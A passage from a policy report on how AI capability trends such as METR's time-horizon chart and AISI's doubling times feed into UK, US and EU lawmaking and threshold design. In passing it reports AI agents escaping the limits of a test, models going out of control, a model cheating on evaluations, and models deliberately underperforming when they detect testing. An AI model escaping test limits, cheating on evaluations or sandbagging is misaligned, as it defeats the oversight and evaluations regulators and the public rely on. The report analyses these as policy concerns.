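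The doubling time therefore added urgency to the letter but no new remedies. The ministers could have sent the same list if AISI had still put the doubling time at eight months, so the loose wording was fairly harmless. According to the letter, most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, so fixing those weaknesses is worthwhile at any plausible rate of AI progress.

A rate of change is well suited to deciding how often to repeat an assessment. A board that reviews cyber risk once a year would face an eightfold increase in task length between reviews if task length doubles every four months, and less than a threefold increase if it doubles every eight. The ministers could have used the rate to suggest an interval, but they asked boards to discuss the subject at their next meeting "and then regularly", without suggesting one.

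The timing of the letter suggests that one model's result mattered more than the trend. AISI had its faster estimate in February, but the ministers wrote in April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They opened with that model and AISI's test of it, and gave the doubling time afterwards. They also mentioned that OpenAI had expanded its trusted access programme for cyber work the night before. The trend helped them argue that Mythos Preview was not an isolated case, which they could not have shown from a single result.

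### What ministers told Parliament

On 26 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked about the risks that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, poses to jobs and the economy. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that, according to AISI, AI had become much more capable in the previous year and a half, and she called continued growth "almost certain" (*Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026, Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record).

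Whether that goes beyond the evidence depends on what the minister meant by "growth", which she did not specify. Next year's best models will very likely score higher than this year's, and AISI found the direction of change consistent across models and methods. Continued growth at the same rate is a much stronger claim, and AISI said in May that its curve is not a prediction. The House of Lords Library was more careful in a briefing for peers that also drew on the Trends Report. It noted that some capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving, and that nobody knows how quickly they will advance.

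Other ministers used different wording within weeks. Asked on 3 February when superintelligence would arrive, Lord Leong replied that there was considerable debate and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a written answer of 5 March, also on Parallel Parliament, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote of preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". Parliament also heard that growth was almost certain. The three statements are compatible, but a legislator could not have worked out a planning assumption from them.

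### How peers and MPs argue for an AI bill

Peers who want legislation have mostly relied on evidence other than capability trends. On 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes of Richmond opened a debate on the case for an AI bill covering all sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to the official transcript republished by Westminster Brief, speakers cited Mythos, the head of MI5, the Pope, Nobel laureates and a finding that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. None gave a measured doubling time, although ministers had sent one to business leaders seven weeks earlier.

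Lord Tarassenko, who wants to make AISI an independent body established by law, came closest to making a trend argument. He told the debate that Anthropic saw a better than even chance of AI improving itself by 2028, and he wanted AISI's new status in place by then so that it could advise on AI designed by AI. An official might use a forecast this way to set a legislative deadline, but this date was a company's judgement, not an extrapolation from test results. Lord Harper, a Conservative, argued for speed from past experience, saying he did not want to be "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time", as had happened with the Online Safety Act.

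Earlier debates followed the same pattern. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He quoted the Trends Report's warning about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" but not its doubling time (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a debate on the same subject that winter, Lord Fairfax of Cameron feared that governments might have a window of "only, say, five years", and another speaker feared it might be less, but neither offered a calculation.

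One reason may be that outside groups brief the speakers. Lord Hunt and Lord Fairfax both thanked ControlAI, a group campaigning for binding rules on the most powerful models, for its support. In Westminster Brief's transcript of Lord Fairfax's debate, one speaker remarks that others have already used some of his or her prepared quotations. An evaluator who wants legislators to use rates would probably have to reach the people who brief them.

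Rates are also awkward to use in a two-minute speech. A peer who says that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months has to explain why that calls for a law, whereas a quote from a Nobel laureate on extinction already includes the conclusion.

In its replies, the government accepts that AI is moving fast. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a minister agrees that developments "are indeed rapid" and adds that existing regulators can take account of them. In the June debate, the minister said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, because sector regulators understand the risks in their own fields. On 16 July, a peer complained of a "wait and see" attitude and added that AI "also sees, but it does not wait". According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister answered that the government relied on AISI's advice and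 would legislate where it needed to.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether regulators of medicine, finance or energy can deal with risks that arise when a company develops a model, before anyone uses it in those sectors. They disagree little about speed, so a more precise doubling time would not settle the dispute. It might even help the government's case, because waiting looks safer when an institute is tracking AI closely.

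But a rate can be used to test the government's plan to wait for AISI's advice, though none of the speakers in June or July used one that way. Suppose AISI reports a gap in the law and Parliament then takes eight months to close it, as long as the EU took to amend the AI Act. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would more than triple in that time. Waiting is safe only if AISI warns ministers early enough to allow for that growth and they act at once.

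Members of the House of Commons have argued from recent events too. One MP cited "recent rapid advances" in models' ability to find software vulnerabilities and asked whether the government would change its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Westminster Brief records that the minister pointed to AISI on the related question of how the government engages with AI companies. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister dated 4 September, began with a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test.

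### Senator Sanders and METR's chart

Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with more influence in the United States. They write that it "helped catalyze advocacy for a slowdown" before the subject reached American front pages in the summer of 2026, and they name Senator Bernie Sanders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the advocates.

On 25 February 2026, according to the Congressional Record, Sanders told the Senate that the length of tasks AI can complete "is doubling roughly every 7 months", and he named METR as the source. He left out that these were software tasks and that the figure was for a 50% success rate. But unlike Kendall and Jarvis, he said what was doubling, and he repeated "the length of tasks" for emphasis. His seven-month figure was also less alarming than the doubling time of 131 days that METR had published a few weeks earlier for models released since 2023.

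Sanders gave the figure one sentence in a long speech and spent far more time on jobs. He cited his own committee report's estimate that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million US jobs over a decade. He also discussed the wealth of the industry's owners, children's use of AI companions, and the electricity that data centres need. He said that "for all of these reasons" he would soon introduce a bill to ban new AI data centres.

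Sanders had called for that moratorium before the speech. *'Slow this thing down'*, a press report from his Senate office about an event in California a few days earlier, says he "reissued" the call there. So the Senate speech shows that he found METR's number useful, but not that it changed his mind.

The US Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) does not mention METR or any measured rate of progress. Its findings, which open the bill and explain why the law is needed, consist almost entirely of statements by executives and scientists. Some give timeframes, such as a prediction by the head of Microsoft AI that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A measured trend would have been a better basis than an executive's guess, though the industry would find it harder to dispute a quotation from one of its own leaders. The moratorium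 would end when Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and the environment, regardless of how fast AI advances. According to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026), most lawmakers in both parties have rejected the idea.

By the summer, Sanders could cite specific incidents, which were stronger material than a doubling time. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause development. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that he cited incidents in which the companies' models had gone out of control, and researchers' use of AI to develop new viruses. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate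 office, justifies the bill by citing the same kinds of event and the companies' promises to pause. The closest it comes to a trend is Casar's remark that AI had gone from the first ChatGPT to uncontrollable models "in just four years".

Incidents probably replaced the chart because an incident has a date, a company responsible and sometimes a victim, and is direct evidence that control can fail. A trend in task length shows only that models are becoming more capable, and a listener can accept that and still see no reason for a ban.

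Second-hand evidence suggests that the White House, too, responded to a single model. METR had presented its trend to the US government in March 2025, in comments on the AI Action Plan. Lord Taylor said in a Lords debate in June 2026 that President Trump had just created a framework for vetting powerful new models before their release, and that it "stemmed from" Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Peers in that debate disagreed on whether the vetting was compulsory.

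### Whether trend evidence changes decisions

Few officials seem to have known about the trend shortly before METR published its chart. In the programme's summary of *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive recorded in February 2025, policymakers "remain largely unaware" of what is coming. During the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that policymakers were "a little bit aware" but had not reacted as they would if they fully understood, and Barnes agreed. She also said that people assume experts are on top of the problem and would raise the alarm, but they are not, and that METR did not have enough staff to do even some obviously useful things.

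Fourteen months later, a senator and two ministers had quoted doubling times in public, so awareness has clearly grown. Investors may have paid closer attention than officials. A New York Times article republished by The Indian Express describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, but does not mention officials among them. It says it is perhaps "only a slight exaggeration" that the chart is holding up the global stock market. METR's researchers told the newspaper they want to find out what is happening in time for policymakers and the public to make good decisions.

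The claim that the chart moved markets needs the same scrutiny as the claim that it moved Sanders. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, but they had commercial reasons for this anyway, and the article does not identify an investment that depended on METR's results. Investors have quoted the chart, however. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks, and they gave METR's doubling time of about seven months. A month later, Sanders cited the same number in a speech calling for a halt to new data centres.

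Some people in AI safety conclude from such cases that measuring general capability is no longer enough and may do harm. A 12-hour time horizon does not imply a course of action, they argue, so readers use it to support plans they already have, and the readers with the most money want to speed up AI development. The chart could also become a target. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to meet. AI companies have similarly tried to beat one another's time horizons, according to The Indian Express. These critics would prefer that evaluators work on tests whose results point to a specific response. For example, if a test shows that people can no longer monitor what a model is doing, the developer should make the model easier to monitor.

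METR published the chart in March 2025, after time horizons had been rising for six years, so it cannot have caused most of the growth it records. The faster rate since 2024 also began before anyone outside METR had seen the chart. It may have encouraged spending since then, but nobody has shown by how much. Tests of whether people can monitor a model can show that a developer should fix something now, but they don't indicate how much more capable models will be when a law takes effect, which is what a legislature has to consider.

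The clearest documented use of trend claims in government is in planning papers. The UK Government Office for Science used METR's growth figures in its scenarios for 2030, and the Department of Health and Social Care then adapted those scenarios for its own planning. This shows that trend claims have influenced what officials prepare for, but not that they have influenced a particular law or budget.

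Public documents probably don't show the full effect of trend claims. In December 2025, AISI wrote that until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its February estimate was also internal, and ministers seem to have received some version of it before the public did. Trend claims may have shaped security or spending decisions that the government has not explained, but outsiders cannot tell unless it publishes its reasons.

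Nguyen and Fithian report a more hopeful comparison from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who likens METR's time-horizon chart to the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles Keeling began in 1958. That curve showed carbon dioxide rising rapidly and gave governments a common reference point for climate strategy. Steinhardt thinks METR's chart could do the same for AI risk.

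Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Keeling curve is a direct measurement of a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that others can criticise and improve. The carbon dioxide record also has no measurement ceiling, whereas METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the best models within a year of the chart's publication. Companies pay for AI that can do longer tasks, while nobody buys carbon dioxide in the atmosphere for its own sake, so a rising line on METR's chart is good news to many of the people who look at it.

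The comparison is also discouraging because governments did not sign the UN climate convention until 1992, 34 years after Keeling's first measurements, and global emissions have risen since. With the same delay, a treaty prompted by METR's chart would be signed in 2059.

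## Rules designed for capabilities that keep changing

Legislators can require developers to send new information as models improve, or let officials change a numerical threshold without a new law, so they don't have to guess the right capability level years in advance. The EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice do both, and each provision needs different evidence from evaluators.

### Forecasts that developers file

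The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to forecast their own progress. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. A company that signs has to divide each major risk, such as cyberattacks, into tiers based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

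METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a forecast could look like. Its example cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the company's estimate, and it lists Kwa and colleagues' time-horizon paper among the relevant research.

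If a company's best model has a two-hour horizon on such challenges, its horizon must double twice to reach eight hours. That takes 8 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and 16 months if it doubles every 8. The company therefore needs a doubling time and a current result on the same tasks, preferably tasks that outside evaluators also use.

A tier can become outdated as quickly as any other test result. METR last updated the template in August 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was passing all of AISI's eight-hour cyber tasks.

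Companies also have a reason to choose late dates in their forecasts. If a company can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, the code requires it to act before going ahead, so forecasting a later date can delay expensive work. One possible remedy is to pool the forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view. That would expose a company whose dates are much later than everyone else's, though companies might copy one another.

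The Commission's AI Office could judge the companies' forecasts better by comparing each one with the date when the company actually crossed the tier, since it receives their frameworks unredacted. After a few years, it would know which companies tend to forecast too late. But it may get new forecasts only once a year, because the code requires a company to reassess its framework every 12 months unless something important changes sooner. At a four-month doubling time, a year-old forecast is three doublings out of date.

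### Thresholds that move

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 computing operations in training. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law as amended to 27 July 2026, says the Commission "shall" amend this threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a duty to update the number. However, Article 51 sets no timetable, and the threshold was still 10^25 almost two years after the Act entered into force.

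The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could be above 10^25 within a few years.

Article 51 gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, and they can call for opposite changes. More efficient hardware lets more developers exceed 10^25, so the Commission would have to raise the threshold to cover only the leading developers. It would have to lower the threshold to keep covering every model above a given level of danger, because better algorithms produce the same capability with less computing. The Act is closer to the first approach, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

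To decide, the Commission needs to know how soon models trained with less than 10^25 operations match earlier frontier models. Evaluators can measure this lag only if they know how much computing went into each model. A doubling time for task length would not help, because it contains no information about computing.

One of the code's rules already depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Signatories must protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI estimates for cyber capabilities, the duty might last only about half a year for a new frontier model. The exemption adjusts as open-weight models improve, without anyone amending it. But it does not specify a test, and the lag varies by test, so a company could choose one that ends its duty sooner.

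### Reviews, alerts and interim updates

Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The most important information in the update is whether the model has crossed into a higher tier.

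The code itself also needs reviewing. Its lead drafters suggested doing this on a regular schedule, such as every two years, so that companies can predict changes, with emergency updates in rare cases. A capability measure that doubles every four months would double six times in two years. Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI that transforms the economy arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

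A review interval can also become too long after a rule takes effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed by two rival countries whose computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six, even though neither country's models had improved during the pause. In this illustrative scenario, yearly inspections would be frequent enough at the start but not by the end.

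A standing body can act between reviews. Under Article 51, a scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission can then classify the model as having systemic risk, even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The panel needs to hear about threshold crossings as soon as evaluators find them. Someone also has to look for them. In July 2025, the code's lead drafters wrote that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier, and they proposed a foresight unit to do it.

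The *International AI Safety Report* has used interim updates to supply evidence between its full editions. The UK government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is at AISI, according to *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The second update, released in November 2025, found that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. An update gives officials in many countries the same recent evidence, though it creates no legal duties.

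The table below summarises what each provision needs. Where the law or code sets no interval, the table suggests one.

| Provision | What evaluators need to supply | How often | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | a current result and a rate on the same tasks | yearly, or after a major change | doubling time |
| 10^25 threshold | scores together with training compute | once or twice a year | lag |
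| Exemption from security duties | a comparison of open and closed models | after each strong open-weight release | lag |
| Reports on the most capable models | results for each risk tier | every six months | threshold crossing |
| Scientific panel's alerts | results for a particular model | as soon as they are available | threshold crossing |
| Interim updates to the Safety Report | new results from many developers | two or three times a year | all three |

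### Three threshold designs compared

Suppose a government finds that models able to complete eight-hour cyber tasks need stricter safeguards than the law requires. How far capability moves before those safeguards apply depends on how the law sets its threshold:

- **Fixed threshold.** Only new legislation can change it, which takes 36 months, about as long as the AI Act took.
- **Yearly review.** In the worst case, models reach eight hours just after a review. Officials notice 12 months later and need three more months to change the rule.
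- **Measured crossing.** The law already lists the eight-hour level and the safeguards that go with it. Evaluators test new models every two months and take a month to confirm a result.

The last two columns show the time horizon the best models would have reached by then:

| Design | Longest delay | Four-month doubling time | Eight-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 36 months | 4,096 hours (about two working years) | 181 hours (just over a working month) |
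| Yearly review | 15 months | 108 hours | 29 hours |
| Measured crossing | 3 months | 13 hours | 10 hours |

The top row, which is not a forecast, shows that the outcome depends heavily on the doubling time under a fixed threshold but very little under a measured crossing. A government unsure whether the doubling time is four months or eight can avoid much of this problem by choosing a design that responds quickly.

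A fixed threshold works well if legislators choose the right level, because it applies as soon as a model reaches it. A fast legislature can also be quicker than a slow review. If an amendment took eight months, as the EU's did in 2026, and the doubling time were four months, models would reach about 32 hours in that period, well below the 108 hours in the yearly review's worst case.

The measured crossing would also work less well in practice than the table suggests, because test results are uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. If the law required the bottom of the interval to reach eight hours, a model with equally uncertain results would need a central estimate of about 18 hours to trigger it. If time horizons double every four months, that adds almost five months, and models would reach about 30 hours instead of 13 before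 the safeguards applied. Using the central estimate would trigger the safeguards sooner, but some companies would then face duties because a test overestimated their model's time horizon.

The threshold for a measured capability, like the triggers that start government preparations, has to be below the level that worries officials so that companies have time to prepare.

METR has published a template for a company's own policy that ties precautions to benchmark scores. A developer keeps to lighter precautions as long as its models score below set levels, and stricter ones take effect if a model exceeds them. METR deliberately set the levels low because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities.

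### Legal certainty

Companies need to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars training it. A threshold based on computing power helps because developers have to plan their computing power in advance, whereas they can get a capability score only after at least some of the training. Pinsent Masons explains that under the AI Act, developers are expected to know beforehand that they will cross 10^25 floating-point operations. They have two weeks to notify the AI Office, and can then argue that their model does not pose systemic risk.

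Article 51 reduces this problem by using computing power to create a presumption that companies can plan for, while also allowing capability tests to bring a model under the rules. Under METR's template, companies estimate how much training compute it would take to exceed the template's benchmark levels. The estimate could be wrong, but a company that trains a model far beyond its predecessors has good reason to expect new duties.

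Companies also need to know that an evaluator will not move them over a threshold by changing the test. This could have happened when METR enlarged its test suite, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. A law that relies on a test suite should require notice before a new version counts. It should also specify how to score cheating, because GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or over 270 hours depending on how cheating was scored.

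### Tests that wear out or invite underperformance

A law that names a test suite will stop working when models reach the highest capability level the suite can measure, perhaps after only one or two yearly reviews. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and others that evaluators keep secret. A law can allow the tests to change by defining the capability level in human terms, such as cyber tasks that take a person eight hours, and appointing an independent body to choose the tests.

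The law can also put the burden of proof on the developer. If a test suite is too easy to show that a model is below the threshold, the law could treat the model as having crossed it. Some harmless models would then face extra duties, but companies would have a reason to help pay for harder tests. Without such a clause, a saturated suite favours developers, because nobody can show that their models have reached the next tier.

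Linking duties to a score also gives companies a reason to want a low score. A company can get one without falsifying anything by putting less effort into the test, for example by skipping the kind of scaffold improvements that raised a leading model's success rate in AISI's cyber tests. A model might also do badly on purpose, and the code's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is being evaluated and underperforming.

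The code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to allow for weak testing in their safety margins. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. These measures make underperformance harder to hide, but outside evaluators may have less time and computing power than the company. Evidence from actual use can help, and CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office and signatories discussed on 17 July how it could complement pre-release tests. If customers regularly use a model for work it failed in testing, the AI Office has good reason to test it again.

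### Legislating for a trend that stops

Rules that take effect when a measured capability crosses a threshold are fairly safe if progress slows. They take effect later or never, and the government has wasted only what it spent on testing and preparation. Rules that have an expected rate of progress written into them are much riskier.

Suppose a law covers models with a time horizon of at least eight hours, which is the level of the best models when it passes. To keep the law focused on the frontier, legislators make the threshold double automatically every four months. If the best models' time horizon doubles only every eight months, then after two years the threshold will be 512 hours and the best models will be at 64 hours. The law will then cover no models, even though the best ones will be much more capable than those it was written for.

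If a law imposes stricter duties on fixed dates because legislators expect more dangerous models by then, companies have to comply even if progress stops. A doubling time is better used to decide when to hold the next review or begin preparing. An error in the rate then shifts that work by a few months instead of making the law useless.

### Rules that need no capability measure

Some duties avoid these problems because they depend on what has happened, regardless of any test score. Under the code, a company has to report a serious incident within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved:

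| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines don't become outdated when models improve. A company also can't avoid the duty by scoring badly on a test, although it can try to avoid finding out that its model was involved.

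Experts rate this kind of rule highly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, and they rated safety incident reporting and security information sharing as the most effective across several kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that these two measures would be effective. These are opinions, and the survey predates most of the models discussed here, but neither measure depends on how capable a model is.

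The code applies only to models with systemic risk, so it still uses capability tests, at least indirectly, to decide which companies have these duties. A legislature could remove that link by requiring incident reports from every developer. It would get more reports about minor products, but it could limit them by requiring reports only when the harm is serious.

The main weakness of incident reporting is that the first report may come after a disaster. The code partly addresses this by making near misses a reason to reassess a model. Incident reporting is also much harder to apply to open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor the people who use them.
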